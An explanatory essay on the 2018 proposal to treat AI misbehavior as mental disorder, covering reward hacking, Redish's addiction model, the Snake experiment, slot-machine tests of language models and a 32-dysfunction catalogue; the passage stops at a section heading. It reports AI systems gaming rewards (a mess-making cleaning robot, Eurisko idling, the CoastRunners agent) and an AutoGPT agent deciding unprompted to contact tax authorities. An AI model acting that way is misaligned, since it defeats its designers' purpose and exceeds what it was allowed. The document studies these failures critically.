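# Treating AI misbehavior as mental disorder: the psychopathological approach to AI safety

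## The 2018 proposal and the argument behind it

The psychopathological approach to AI safety is a proposal to handle harmful behavior in artificial intelligence the way clinicians handle mental disorders, by describing and naming it, looking for its causes, and trying to correct it while preserving what else the system has learned. Psychopathology is the scientific study of mental disorders, their causes and their treatment. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018), the computer scientists Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy suggested applying its methods to machines. They mainly had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical kind of system with humanlike cognitive abilities, but they thought that existing learning methods might already have created the conditions for such disorders. The eight-page paper appeared in the workshop proceedings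 of SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, and presents an argument and a research agenda but no experiment.

### Reward, and how it goes wrong

Most of the paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system, usually called an agent, tries actions and comes to favor those that earn a numerical reward. The agent does not simply grab the largest reward in reach. It estimates how much reward will follow from a situation in the long run, and it counts later rewards for less: a reward *k* steps away is worth γ^*k* of its face value, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. After each step the agent corrects its estimate. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the correction depends on the prediction error, the gap between the reward the agent expected and what it got:

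δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *V*(*s*) is the estimate for the situation it has left, and *V*(*s*′) is the estimate for the one it has reached. The error raises the old estimate if positive and lowers it if negative, and learning stops once the predictions are right.

That equation does not include the designer's purpose. In June 2018, the news site Axios covered the proposal in *AI might need a therapist, too* and illustrated the problem with a cleaning robot that earns a reward every time it finishes tidying. The robot may learn to make messes so that it can tidy again. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Wireheading is pursuing the reward signal itself at the expense of the goal behind it. Behzadan and colleagues use the term wireheading broadly and compare the behavior to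 addiction.

### Precursors

The comparison is much older than the paper. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), titled a chapter of his 1948 book *Cybernetics* "Cybernetics and Psychopathology". Time's *In Man's Image* summarized the parallel. Impulses in a worried brain go round and round and take over more and more of the nerve tissue, and a stray electrical impulse in a large calculating machine can do the same until the whole apparatus oscillates. Engineers treated the problem by jolting the machine with a strong impulse, much as psychiatrists of the day gave patients shock treatment. The web essay *Norbert Wiener* quotes him as writing that he was neither a psychopathologist nor a psychiatrist and had no experience in the field.

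The proposal's discussion of addiction drew on Yampolskiy's earlier paper, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), which traced the word "wirehead" to experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s. Rats with an electrode in a reward area of the brain repeatedly pressed a lever to receive shocks, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, ignored food and water, and died early. Yampolskiy considered drug use the human version of this behavior. The paper gave only two historical examples in machines, both from Eurisko, a discovery program of the late 1970s that could rewrite its own rules. One night the program changed them so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it then satisfied the new rule by doing nothing until morning. Yampolskiy cautioned against equating such behavior with human pleasure seeking, because nobody knows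 how to make a computer feel pleasure.

The word "psychopathology" was also already in use in robotics. In *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, Atkinson (2015) defined it as the study of the fault modes of the human mind and asked what the fault modes of an autonomous machine would be. Atkinson began with HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and attributed the killing to a goal conflict in which the secret mission outranked the default policy of protecting the crew, so the planner relaxed the policy. Atkinson expected such faults because real systems must decide with too little time and information, but warned that the analogy with human disorder "will stretch only so far".

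Behzadan and colleagues also rely on Ashrafian (2016), *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?*, but they reverse its argument about the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts exactly like a person but has no consciousness. They credit Ashrafian with arguing that a robot that can act just like a human must also be prone to human abnormalities, whether or not it is conscious. Ashrafian wrote that a zombie by definition could *not* suffer from mental illness, and that mental dysfunction cannot exist without a conscious agent. Clarke (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, also reasons from consciousness to illness, arguing that an AGI would be a person, meaning a conscious entity that creates knowledge, and that people can fall ill. The 2018 program needs a concept of disorder that does not depend on whether an AI is conscious, which Ashrafian does not supply.

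### The argument and the agenda

With the background removed, the reasoning of 2018 runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI will be too complex for the formal methods by which engineers establish what a system can and cannot do.
2. Human minds are just as hard to analyze, and researchers cope by studying them at several higher levels of description, psychopathology among them.
3. Failures of AI systems resemble psychological disorders.
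4. So the methods of psychopathology should help people to detect, classify and correct those failures.

The formal methods are controllability analysis, which determines whether some input can drive a system into a chosen state, and reachability analysis, which determines what states the system can enter. To support the resemblance between AI misbehavior and mental disorder, the paper compares wireheading to delusion and addiction, and a run of extremely negative rewards during learning to depression and post-traumatic stress. It also counts all misaligned behavior, meaning whatever harms the agent or society, as a disorder. This broad definition does more harm than good, because calling a harmful behavior a disorder then adds no information.

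The 2018 paper points to a mechanism beneath the behavior in only one place. It says that temporal-difference learning was inspired by the brain's dopamine system, and that neuroscientists then used the algorithm's mathematics to model dopamine cells and study schizophrenia. In the usual history, the algorithm grew out of psychological theories of animal learning, and the match with recordings from dopamine cells came later. Either way, ideas have passed between AI research and the study of minds and brains, which supports the analogy for reinforcement learners better than similar symptoms could.

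The agenda has three parts: modeling, diagnosis and treatment. Researchers would first use simulated worlds to watch disorders arise. Diagnosis would involve detecting anomalous behavior and then classifying it with a catalogue that both people and machines can read. The catalogue would be patterned on the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's list of disorders and their criteria. Treatment would involve retraining in controlled settings and manipulating the reward signal from outside.

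### Does complexity lead to psychiatry?

The concern about complexity has held up well. Atkinson shared it, arguing that an autonomous system has so many possible states that ordinary software testing cannot establish confidence in it. The implications are less clear. Behzadan and colleagues list neuroscience, cognitive science, psychology, psychiatry, sociology and criminology as levels at which people study human misbehavior, and complexity alone does not favor one over another. They chose psychopathology for the practical reason that they want to diagnose and correct misbehavior, which is the field's purpose.

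Researchers can also observe and control more in a machine than in a patient. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that researchers can put identical copies of one machine through every condition of an experiment, keep a complete record of its inputs and intervene directly on its internal variables. No psychiatrist can do any of this with a person. Clinicians work from symptoms partly because they have little else, so engineers would still have more to work from even if an AI system were as intricate as a brain.

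Psychiatry's own categories are a further difficulty. In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, criticized the DSM for its lack of validity, on the grounds that its diagnoses rest on agreement about clusters of symptoms and not on any laboratory measure. The institute steered its research away from DSM categories and toward its own framework, the Research Domain Criteria, which starts from functions such as fear, reward and attention and cuts across diagnoses. Clinicians still use the DSM, and there are other competing theories of what a disorder is. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, had to choose among these before testing anything. They rejected the DSM and brain-based theories as too dependent on subjective experience or a biological body, and adopted the psychologist Denny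 Borsboom's network theory, which defines a disorder as a set of symptoms that keep one another going. For example, guilt can feed low mood, which feeds hopelessness, which in turn feeds guilt.

An engineer who adopts a brain-based theory would look for a faulty component, but on the network theory there may be no such component, only a loop among parts that each work normally. A catalogue modeled on the DSM would group cases by their symptoms and leave open whether a component is faulty. The proposal could still work, since doctors often successfully treat conditions they cannot explain, but psychopathology offers AI safety several rival theories rather than a settled body of knowledge.

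### Resemblance and mechanism

Schulz and Scheuber use learned helplessness as a cautionary example. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks they could not stop. When the dogs later had a way out, they did not take it. Psychologists long thought the dogs had learned to expect that nothing they did would matter. But passivity may instead be the default response to prolonged shock, which an animal learns to suppress when it has control. Both accounts predicted the same behavior, so shock experiments alone could not separate them. Amat and colleagues did so by silencing a region of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending their shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn it, but a day later, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the default account predicts. Similar behavior in a machine and a person is even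 weaker evidence of a common cause than the behavior of these animals was of what made them passive.

The cleaning robot's behavior, which Axios described as compulsive-seeming, could likewise have different causes. Psychologists test for habit by making an outcome worthless after training and seeing whether the subject carries on. An action chosen for its outcome stops, while a habit continues. A robot that plans ahead with a model of what its actions bring would stop making messes as soon as tidying lost its value. A robot that merely stores a value for each action would continue until new experience lowered that value. Before the test, an observer could not tell the two robots apart. Schulz and Scheuber describe a similar unresolved dispute in psychiatry over whether patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder have habits that are too strong or a poor understanding of which action brings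 which outcome. They also audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. Only three compared competing psychiatric theories, and none of those settled the question.

Behzadan and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that descriptive similarities give "some insights", but that engineering requires formal and mathematical models of them. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) shows how a loose comparison can be made formal. Prasad built seven disorder-like states into agents in small grid worlds, each by changing one term of the reward or the discount factor, γ. In the simplest, impulsivity, the agent can take a reward of 0.5 nearby or 1.0 farther away, and once γ falls below about 0.89, the nearer reward is worth more to it. Agents with ordinary settings took the nearer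 reward 46% of the time, and those with a strongly reduced γ nearly always did.

Compulsive checking was harder to model and is more instructive. People who repeatedly check the stove seem to do so out of doubt, so Prasad's first model penalized the agent for uncertainty. Checking went down, because the penalty rewarded decisiveness. The verbal analogy had been plausible, and only the attempt to formalize it showed that it was misleading. A fixed bonus for returning to a checkpoint did no better, because the agent ignored the bonus below a certain threshold and did nothing but check above it. Graded checking appeared only when each return within an episode earned half the reward of the one before, a formal version of the clinical idea that reassurance wears off.

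Still, Prasad wrote these terms by hand, and concedes that it is no surprise when an agent avoids what it is penalized for. Prasad puts more weight on patterns that nobody coded, such as mania and anxiety producing opposite behavior. That pattern is less surprising than it sounds, since the two states come from opposite penalties on the same quantity. Models like these can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a symptom, but not that an unmodified agent fails by the same mechanism.

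### Three strengths of the analogy

Someone who calls a machine addicted or anxious may be making any of three claims, which need very different evidence. The most modest is that psychiatry provides a shared vocabulary for describing behavior, without implying anything about its causes. For example, "addictive" is a quick way to describe an agent that keeps returning to one source of reward and neglects its task, and shared names can help people compare incidents.

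A bolder claim is that what clinicians know about a disorder helps predict when a machine will misbehave or which remedy will work. The test is whether psychiatry supplies something that engineers would not have thought of anyway. Retraining a faulty agent, for instance, fails this test because engineers would have thought of it without psychiatry. The 2018 argument depends on this claim, and its engineering aims require nothing stronger.

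The boldest claim is that the same mechanism produces the symptom in both machine and person. The 2018 paper's remarks on dopamine suggest this but don't assert it. *Medicine for artificial intelligence*, an article from October 2025, does assert it, arguing that AI can have diseases because it resembles the human brain in structure and function. The helplessness experiments show why such a general resemblance is weak evidence. Researchers have to specify the mechanism, then test it where rival explanations predict different results. Ashrafian had also noticed a risk of circular reasoning, in which similar disorders imply similar minds and similar minds imply similar disorders.

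### Reception

The paper drew some press and little visible debate. Axios reported on it, noting that depressed robots were thought experiments given the AI of the day, and quoted Behzadan's hope that the research would also give "a deeper insight into human psychology". Within months, the authors followed the paper with an experiment on addiction using the game of Snake, *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018). In 2023 Behzadan discussed the idea and the general difficulty of getting an AGI to pursue the objective its designers intended on the Data Skeptic podcast, in an episode titled *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety in AGI*.

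Psychiatric language has since become common in work on AI, but that work does not necessarily derive from the 2018 paper. Lee and colleagues address a similar question but do not cite it. Prasad's account of earlier research covers computational psychiatry and models of emotion but does not mention it. Psychopathia Machinalis, a scheme of 32 machine dysfunctions covered in Live Science's *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say*, uses the DSM as a model, as the 2018 authors had recommended, but anyone looking for a template would have found the DSM without their recommendation.

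The best-known use of the label came in 2025, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, started an "AI psychiatry" team within its research on the inner workings of neural networks. The name isn't evidence that the team drew on the work of Behzadan and colleagues, either. In related research, described in *Persona vectors*, the company looks for patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits, and loosely compares them to parts of the brain.

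## What counts as a disorder, and addiction as the test case

Behzadan and colleagues define disorder twice. In their introduction, disorders are changes in thought and behavior that harm the long-term objectives of the individual or of society. Later they adopt a definition they attribute to the American Psychiatric Association: a psychological syndrome or pattern that goes with distress, disability, a higher risk of death or a significant loss of autonomy. They explain autonomy as the pursuit of objectives, so the definition can cover a reward-seeking machine even if it has no feelings. Neither definition requires that anything in the mind has broken down. Ordinary grief fits the second, although few clinicians would call it a disorder.

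Disorders are recognized in practice by four marks, known as the four Ds: deviance from the norm, distress, dysfunction, and danger to oneself or others. Some of these transfer poorly to machines. If a company ships a million copies of a model with the same flaw, no copy deviates from the rest. Distress requires feelings, which a machine may not have. Danger is easy to apply, but safety engineers already look for it, which leaves dysfunction as the remaining candidate.

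### What is a machine for?

In 1992 Jerome Wakefield, a theorist of psychiatry, proposed that a disorder is a *harmful dysfunction*. The neuroscientist Redish explains in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) that a dysfunction is a system's failure to work as intended, while "harmful" reflects a society's choice of what to change. By this definition, neither tribal war nor synesthesia, in which people may see colors when they hear sounds, is a disorder. Tribal war does enormous harm but probably reflects the natural evolution of human behavior, and synesthesia is a dysfunction that does no harm.

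Schulz and Scheuber read Wakefield differently. They think the harm must fall on the person who has the dysfunction, and they leave open whether anything can harm a machine. On their reading, an AI system might never count as having a disorder. The 2018 program therefore needs Redish's version, in which people decide which failures are worth correcting.

It also needs an account of what a machine's function is. Evolution determines the function of a human mental mechanism, at least in principle. A machine's function could be what its designer intended, the objective it was trained on, or its own long-term reward, and these can conflict. The mess-making cleaning robot is dysfunctional only by the standard of its designer, who wanted a clean room. It meets its training objective very well and collects more reward over time than an honest robot would.

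Suppose that a criminal trains a chatbot to talk people out of their savings, and it does so successfully. The chatbot works as its designer intended, meets its training objective and earns high reward, so it is harmful but not dysfunctional by any of the three standards. Behzadan and colleagues would have to call it disordered because it harms society. That label is a poor guide to action, because treatment restores a function and this chatbot has lost none. Engineers could retrain it for another purpose, but the criminal would still be the underlying problem.

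Designer's intent is the most useful standard for safety work. But intentions are often vague, and the company that trains a model may want something different from the business that deploys it. A more serious problem is that any departure from what the designer wanted then counts as a dysfunction, and engineers already call that a fault. The word "disorder" is useful only if it refers to a narrower class of faults that have something in common. Addiction is the most promising candidate, because neuroscientists have modeled it with the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

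### Redish's model of addiction

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), started from the hypothesis that the brain's dopamine signal carries the prediction error, δ. Normally, learning cancels this error, and a fully expected reward no longer triggers a burst of dopamine. But cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected the drug. Redish represented this with an extra term, *D*, and did not let the error fall below it. Leaving aside the treatment of delays, the error becomes:

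δ = max{ *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) + *D*, *D* }

Each update changes *V*(*s*) by the error times the learning rate η. So every dose adds at least η*D* to the value of the situation that led to the drug, and the value keeps rising as long as the drug-taking continues. Without the floor, *V*(*s*) would settle at *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) + *D*, and the drug would act like a natural reward that was larger by *D*.

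In Redish's simulations, the drug gave an ordinary reward of 1.0 and an uncancellable surge of only 0.025. With experience, this small surge led the agent to choose the drug more and more often, although a large enough alternative reward could still outweigh the drug. Raising the cost reduced drug-taking only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish doubted that the drug's value grows without limit, since the body compensates for repeated doses. In a version where dopamine lost 1% of its effect with each dose, all values stayed finite and the agent behaved much the same.

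Redish also used the model to make a testable prediction about *blocking*. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then starts to accompany the tone, the animal learns little about the light, because it already expects the food and so has no prediction error to learn from. Under the model, cocaine always produces a prediction error, so Redish predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 and found that it did occur.

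A 2010 experiment by Marks and colleagues also went against Redish's model. Rats first learned that two levers gave equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value because each dose still brought a dopamine surge, but the results did not fit this. The evidence better supported a prediction that dopamine would surge both at the cue and at the drug itself, although the two surges occurred in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a reward region of the brain.

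These results could be reconciled if the model describes a vulnerable minority rather than drug use in general, which is a narrower claim than the original one. In experiments, most animals that take drugs cut back when the drug becomes harder or more painful to get. *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014) tested rats with both food and nicotine. All of them showed blocking for food, and most showed it for nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. As of 2021, nobody knew whether such rats would also cross an electrified floor to get cocaine.

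Redish now regards addiction as a symptom with several possible causes. One is a runaway value. Others are forming habits too quickly, holding false beliefs about a drug's consequences, and caring too little about the future. The right treatment depends on the cause. If the same is true of machines, an engineer who diagnoses addiction still has to find its cause before knowing what to repair.

### The Snake experiment

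Behzadan and colleagues set out to extend Redish's model to artificial agents. They used the video game Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid, grows each time it eats, and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Their grid was 8 × 8 cells, and the snake started 4 cells long. A "healthy" seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one cell longer. A "drug" gave *k* times as much reward and added *u* cells. They defined addictive behavior as compulsively pursuing short-term reward at the expense of the agent's long-run total. The function it impairs is therefore the agent's own long-run reward, so the mess-making robot does not count as addicted.

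They compared three settings. In the baseline the drug did nothing (*k* = *u* = 0), and in the other two it paid well at once but used up space:

| Item | Reward | Cells added | Reward per cell | Reward from 60 free cells at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Drug, *k* = 1.5, *u* = 4 | 30 | 4 | 7.5 | 450 |
| Drug, *k* = 6, *u* = 8 | 120 | 8 | 15 | 900 |

Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that should guarantee addiction. Suppose that the snake can eat either a drug or a seed. The agent prefers the drug if the extra immediate reward, (*k* − 1) × 20, outweighs the discounted future reward that the drug costs it. That loss cannot exceed the value of filling the whole board with seeds, which is 20 × (*n*² − *L*₀) for a board of side *n* and a snake of starting length *L*₀. So the drug must win if:

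(*k* − 1)/γ > *n*² − *L*₀

The setting with *k* = 6 does not satisfy this condition, although they state that it does. With γ = 0.9, the left side is 5.6 and the right side is 60, so *k* would have to be above 55. The drug must also give less reward per cell than a seed, which requires *u* to be larger than *k*, so a single drug would have to fill almost the entire board.

This mistake does not rule addiction out, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition is also much stricter than it needs to be, because it does not discount future rewards. At γ = 0.9, a snake that ate a seed every five moves would have discounted future rewards totaling only about 29. A drug whose reward is 100 higher than a seed's easily outweighs that.

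But an agent with these values is right to take the drug, because it was trained to maximize *discounted* reward and the drug gives it more. The choice is a mistake only when judged by the total score, which counts late rewards in full. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described human addiction in a similar way, as a rational choice by someone who discounts the future benefits of quitting. Redish proposed the 2004 model as an alternative to theirs, in which a corrupted learning signal eventually drives the agent to choose a smaller reward over larger ones. The Snake agent's drug gives an ordinary reward, and the prediction error disappears once the agent has fully learned to expect it. The experiment therefore leaves out the corrupted signal that made Redish's model a model of addiction.

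The results are also weak. Behzadan and colleagues trained agents 20 times in each setting, for up to 22,000 iterations, and then ran 100 test games. The baseline agents scored best, while those with access to a working drug leveled off early. But the agents with the working drug ate similar numbers of drugs and seeds, with no significant difference, whether the drug's reward was 30 or 120. A snake that went for whatever was nearest would do much the same. Behzadan and colleagues concede that the agents may have been stuck in a local optimum, a mediocre strategy that no small change improves, and that more exploration could fix this. The baseline was also an easier game, because its drug never lengthened the snake. Testing a drug that added eight cells but gave no reward would have helped to separate the effect of the drug's reward from the difficulty of steering a long snake.

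### Language models at a slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) uses "addiction-like" for behavior that resembles the clinical criteria for pathological gambling: losing control of bet sizes, chasing losses, and raising one's goals during play. It makes no claim about craving, withdrawal or suffering. The version for the 2026 NeurIPS conference covers six small models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA-3.1-8B.

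Each model started with $100 at a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so it lost 10% of each bet on average. The best strategy was to stop at once. When every bet was fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0–3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5–72% of games, with LLaMA going bankrupt most often.

Bet size explains part of that gap, since a player can lose $100 in one large bet but needs at least ten $10 bets to lose the same amount. Lee, Shin and colleagues therefore tested three of the models with the same maximum bet in both conditions, requiring the maximum every time in one and allowing any bet up to it in the other. The models that could choose their bets still went bankrupt more often, by an average of 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum, even though their average bets were smaller.

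In a further experiment, LLaMA went bankrupt in 2% of games when its stake was fixed at $70, in 5% when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. Lee, Shin and colleagues conclude that free betting leads to bankruptcy because it lets the model change its stake between rounds, which is how gamblers chase their losses.

This is some evidence that clinical knowledge can help to predict when a model will misbehave, since the clinical literature on loss chasing points to that decision. But chasing may not be the main cause of the bankruptcies. As LLaMA's bankruptcies rose from 2% to 85%, its average bet fell from $68 to $31, while its average game grew from 1 round to 16. A slot machine that takes a tenth of every bet will ruin a player who just keeps playing, and the freedom to bet less may have kept the model playing. Models also escalated their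 bets somewhat. In the main experiment, the share of the balance they bet rose by 58% after a loss when they bet freely, against 10% with fixed bets, where the share rises only because the balance has shrunk.

Some of the models also stopped easily, which compulsion would not readily explain. When the models were told that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best, bankruptcies under free betting fell from 32% to 2% in Gemini and from 15% to zero in Gemma. People with addictions often carry on despite saying that they want to stop, whereas these two models behaved more like players who had misjudged the game. LLaMA may have a more persistent problem, since it still went bankrupt in 47% of games even with this instruction.

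Whether a bankrupt model has malfunctioned depends on what it was supposed to do. The basic prompt gave a balance and a choice between betting and stopping, but no goal, so losing imaginary money was not a failure. Half of the prompts included an instruction to maximize reward, and by that standard continuing to bet was clearly a failure.

### Did the prompts suggest the behavior?

Schulz and Scheuber object that half of the slot-machine prompts hinted at hidden patterns in the machine. That hint describes the belief under study, and the reasoning counted as an "illusion of control" was most prominent in games with the hint. If the hint explains the betting, the experiment gives no evidence of a process shared with human gamblers.

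The objection weakens the evidence from the models' stated reasoning more than the evidence from the bankruptcies. The hint was equally common with fixed and free bets, so it cannot by itself explain the gap in bankruptcies between them, although it might matter more to a model that can vary its bets to exploit a supposed pattern. In a separate run on LLaMA, the gap was stable across four kinds of prompt, two of which lacked the hint. In prompts without the hint, free betting made LLaMA and Gemini, the two models that went bankrupt most, talk *less* about patterns. Lee, Shin and colleagues also ran an investment game with no such hint, in which models could stop or choose among three losing gambles. Asking the models to set their own goals raised bankruptcies from about 19% to 36%, though it made little difference to LLaMA and Gemma.

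The control with equal maximum bets cannot isolate the effect of the hint, because its main results come from prompts that contained the hint and every other optional passage. With the basic prompt, which has none of these passages, the two GPT models never went bankrupt in either condition, and Gemini did worse with free bets at two of the four maximums and better at the other two. This comparison cannot isolate the hint either, because it removes all the optional passages at once. But it shows that, for these three models, being free to choose a bet was not reliably harmful without some further prompting.

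Lee, Shin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside LLaMA and Gemma. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between rounds with bold bets and rounds with cautious ones, controlling for the balance and the stage of the game. Adding this difference to the models' activity during play raised their bets, and removing the same component lowered them. The component therefore influences how much these models bet, but a prudent investor would also have something that does this, and it need not resemble what goes wrong in addiction. Redish's mechanism, at least, cannot be responsible in its original form, because it changes stored values with every dose, and the models' weights, the numbers set in training, stayed the same throughout the game.

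## Diagnosing a machine: catalogues, questionnaires and interviews

To detect abnormal behavior, Behzadan and colleagues (2018) started from two existing ideas in AI safety, tripwires and honeypots. Tripwires raise an alarm when a system crosses a set limit, and honeypots give it a tempting chance to misbehave. They proposed adding software that learns to spot unusual behavior, as intrusion detectors do on computer networks. Their DSM-style catalogue would list disorders that researchers had verified by experiment. Engineers could also question the system, as a psychiatrist examines a patient, and inspect its internal states, which Behzadan and colleagues compared to scanning a brain.

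Researchers have since tried most of these methods on language models, but few have tested whether the resulting diagnoses help predict behavior or choose a repair.

### A catalogue of 32 dysfunctions

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) is the nearest thing to a DSM for machines. It draws on known types of AI failure and public reports of odd behavior, but does not cite the 2018 paper. Its 32 dysfunctions fall on seven axes, which cover failures of knowing, thinking, alignment with human intentions, self-image, tool use, resistance to harmful ideas, and values. Watson and Hessami call the framework "analogical, not literal" and do not claim that machines suffer, but they expect the categories to help engineers anticipate new failures and choose remedies.

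Some entries mostly rename a familiar fault. Synthetic Confabulation is what engineers call hallucination, the fluent invention of false facts. Watson and Hessami want to distinguish it from other sources of falsehood, such as Hallucination of Origin, in which a chatbot makes up a life story, as when Meta's BlenderBot 3 said it grew up in Dayton, Ohio. Parasitic Hyperempathy, in which a chatbot puts the user's comfort ahead of accuracy, is a fuller diagnosis because it includes a cause and a remedy. Watson and Hessami trace the problem to training that rewards niceness too heavily, and they recommend rebalancing the rewards. Engineers already knew the behavior as sycophancy, however, and blamed the same rewards.

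Other entries don't belong. Watson and Hessami define a machine pathology as a persistent pattern that goes beyond simple bugs. Yet they include Cross-Session Context Shunting, in which one user's data appear in another user's session, and attribute it to an implementation bug. Übermenschal Ascendancy, in which an AI throws off human constraints and invents its own values, is at the other extreme. They rate it irreversible and expect it in a self-improving superintelligence, but their real-world example is a 2023 AutoGPT agent that, while researching taxes, decided to report its findings to the tax authorities and tried to do so through outdated software interfaces.

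The categories also overlap. Watson and Hessami use Microsoft's Bing chatbot as the example for eight of the 32 dysfunctions, and they use one *New York Times* report on it to illustrate three, each on a different axis. They expect such overlap and compare it to comorbidity, where one patient has several disorders at once, as human patients often do. But when one conversation gets three diagnoses, an engineer still doesn't know what to fix. Watson and Hessami call the catalogue a first pass and expect later work to merge some categories and add others. The catalogue is not yet the list of experimentally verified disorders that the 2018 paper called for, because much of the evidence in it comes from blogs, journalism and user reports.

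### Testing the catalogue

Watson and Hessami ran a small pilot to test whether people could apply the categories consistently. Twelve colleagues, three of whom called themselves experts, read 20 short cases and chose the best of three diagnoses for each. On average, 83.8% of them chose the most common answer. If all twelve had guessed at random, an average of about 48% would still have done so, because the most common answer is determined from their own votes.

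For one pair of experts, Watson and Hessami also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The result was 0.70. If they would agree on a third of the cases by chance, this means they agreed on about 16 of the 20.

Such agreement is weak evidence that the diagnoses are right. The pilot had no independent correct answers to check them against, and the raters chose from three preselected options instead of the full 32. The wording also sometimes gave the answer away. For example, one case ended with researchers concluding that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the options for that case was a disorder described as lying about its own reasoning process.

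Several cases were ordinary software faults, such as a caching error that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and the faulty trading code that cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Another case was a church that an engineer had founded to worship AI, which is not machine behavior at all. The raters could not answer "none of these", so the pilot could not test whether they would recognize a case that needed no psychiatric label.

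The most telling case is an OpenAI agent that learned to circle three buoys forever in the game CoastRunners, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Engineers call this reward hacking, and it is a textbook example. The raters had to choose among excessive niceness, inventing new goals and pursuing the opposite of its goals. None of these fits, since the agent pursued exactly what its reward favored. Watson and Hessami link reward hacking to a different entry, Terminal Value Rebinding, which they did not give the raters as an option. The engineers' term makes the repair clear, which is to change the reward.

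### Are all AIs psychopaths?

Newspapers have sometimes diagnosed AI as a whole with psychopathy. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, the legal scholar Nerantzi (2025) finds that AI agents and psychopaths both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can still reason well about how to reach a goal. The comparison works only for psychopaths who are strategic and controlled rather than impulsive, and for AI systems built as rational agents that pursue assigned goals.

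A psychopath is a sentient person who could in principle feel remorse but does not, while an AI system, in Nerantzi's view, lacks moral emotions because it is not sentient. Nerantzi compares the two to ask whether moral and criminal responsibility require such emotions, and the difference in cause may not matter for that question. But the comparison is of little use for diagnosis, because if every AI system lacks moral emotions, calling them all psychopaths will not help an engineer find the dangerous one.

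Nerantzi opens with Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath who wrote that there were emotions he knew only through words, reading and imagination. A language model also learns about emotions from text, so its answers to a psychological questionnaire are hard to interpret.

### GPT-4 and the anxiety questionnaire

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 the state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, 20 items about how anxious a person feels at the moment. According to Schulz and Scheuber, GPT-4 scored in the range for little or no anxiety when it saw only the questionnaire, and in the range for high anxiety after a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush. Ben-Zion and colleagues report that a relaxation text placed after the story lowered the score, but not to its starting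 point.

Ben-Zion told Fortune (2025) that AI models do not experience human emotions. The change was also temporary, because it depended on the story being in the model's context, the text the model processes in one conversation. The model's weights stayed the same.

Schulz and Scheuber point out that the scores need not reflect anything like anxiety. A language model's training text includes psychology textbooks, questionnaires and first-person accounts of trauma, so the model can predict how a shaken person would fill in an anxiety questionnaire, and how the same person would do so after relaxing. They call this the *extrapolation explanation*. Under this explanation, the score is only what the training text makes likely after the given story.

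To test this, they asked whether outsiders who knew the same literature could have predicted the results. As outsiders they used other language models, which they gave the texts and a description of what the experiment measured. They counted only forecasts from models not made by OpenAI, because another OpenAI model might match GPT-4 for reasons other than the public literature. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all responded that they were unfamiliar with the study. These models predicted the direction and size of the rise and the fall, but not the score for each text.

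The match shows that the experiment cannot distinguish a model with an anxiety-like state from one without it, because both could give the same answers. It does not rule out such a state in GPT-4. The test is also limited because it covers only one study, and a model that cannot describe a study may still have seen it in training.

Schulz and Scheuber also repeated the experiment on current models, and the forecasts missed two results. In the original study, a vacuum-cleaner manual meant as a neutral control had lowered the score too, but it did not do so again. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell more after the relaxation texts than any model had forecast. Schulz and Scheuber regard this as a reason to examine that model's internals, not as evidence that it had calmed down.

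### Forty-three studies and a demanding standard

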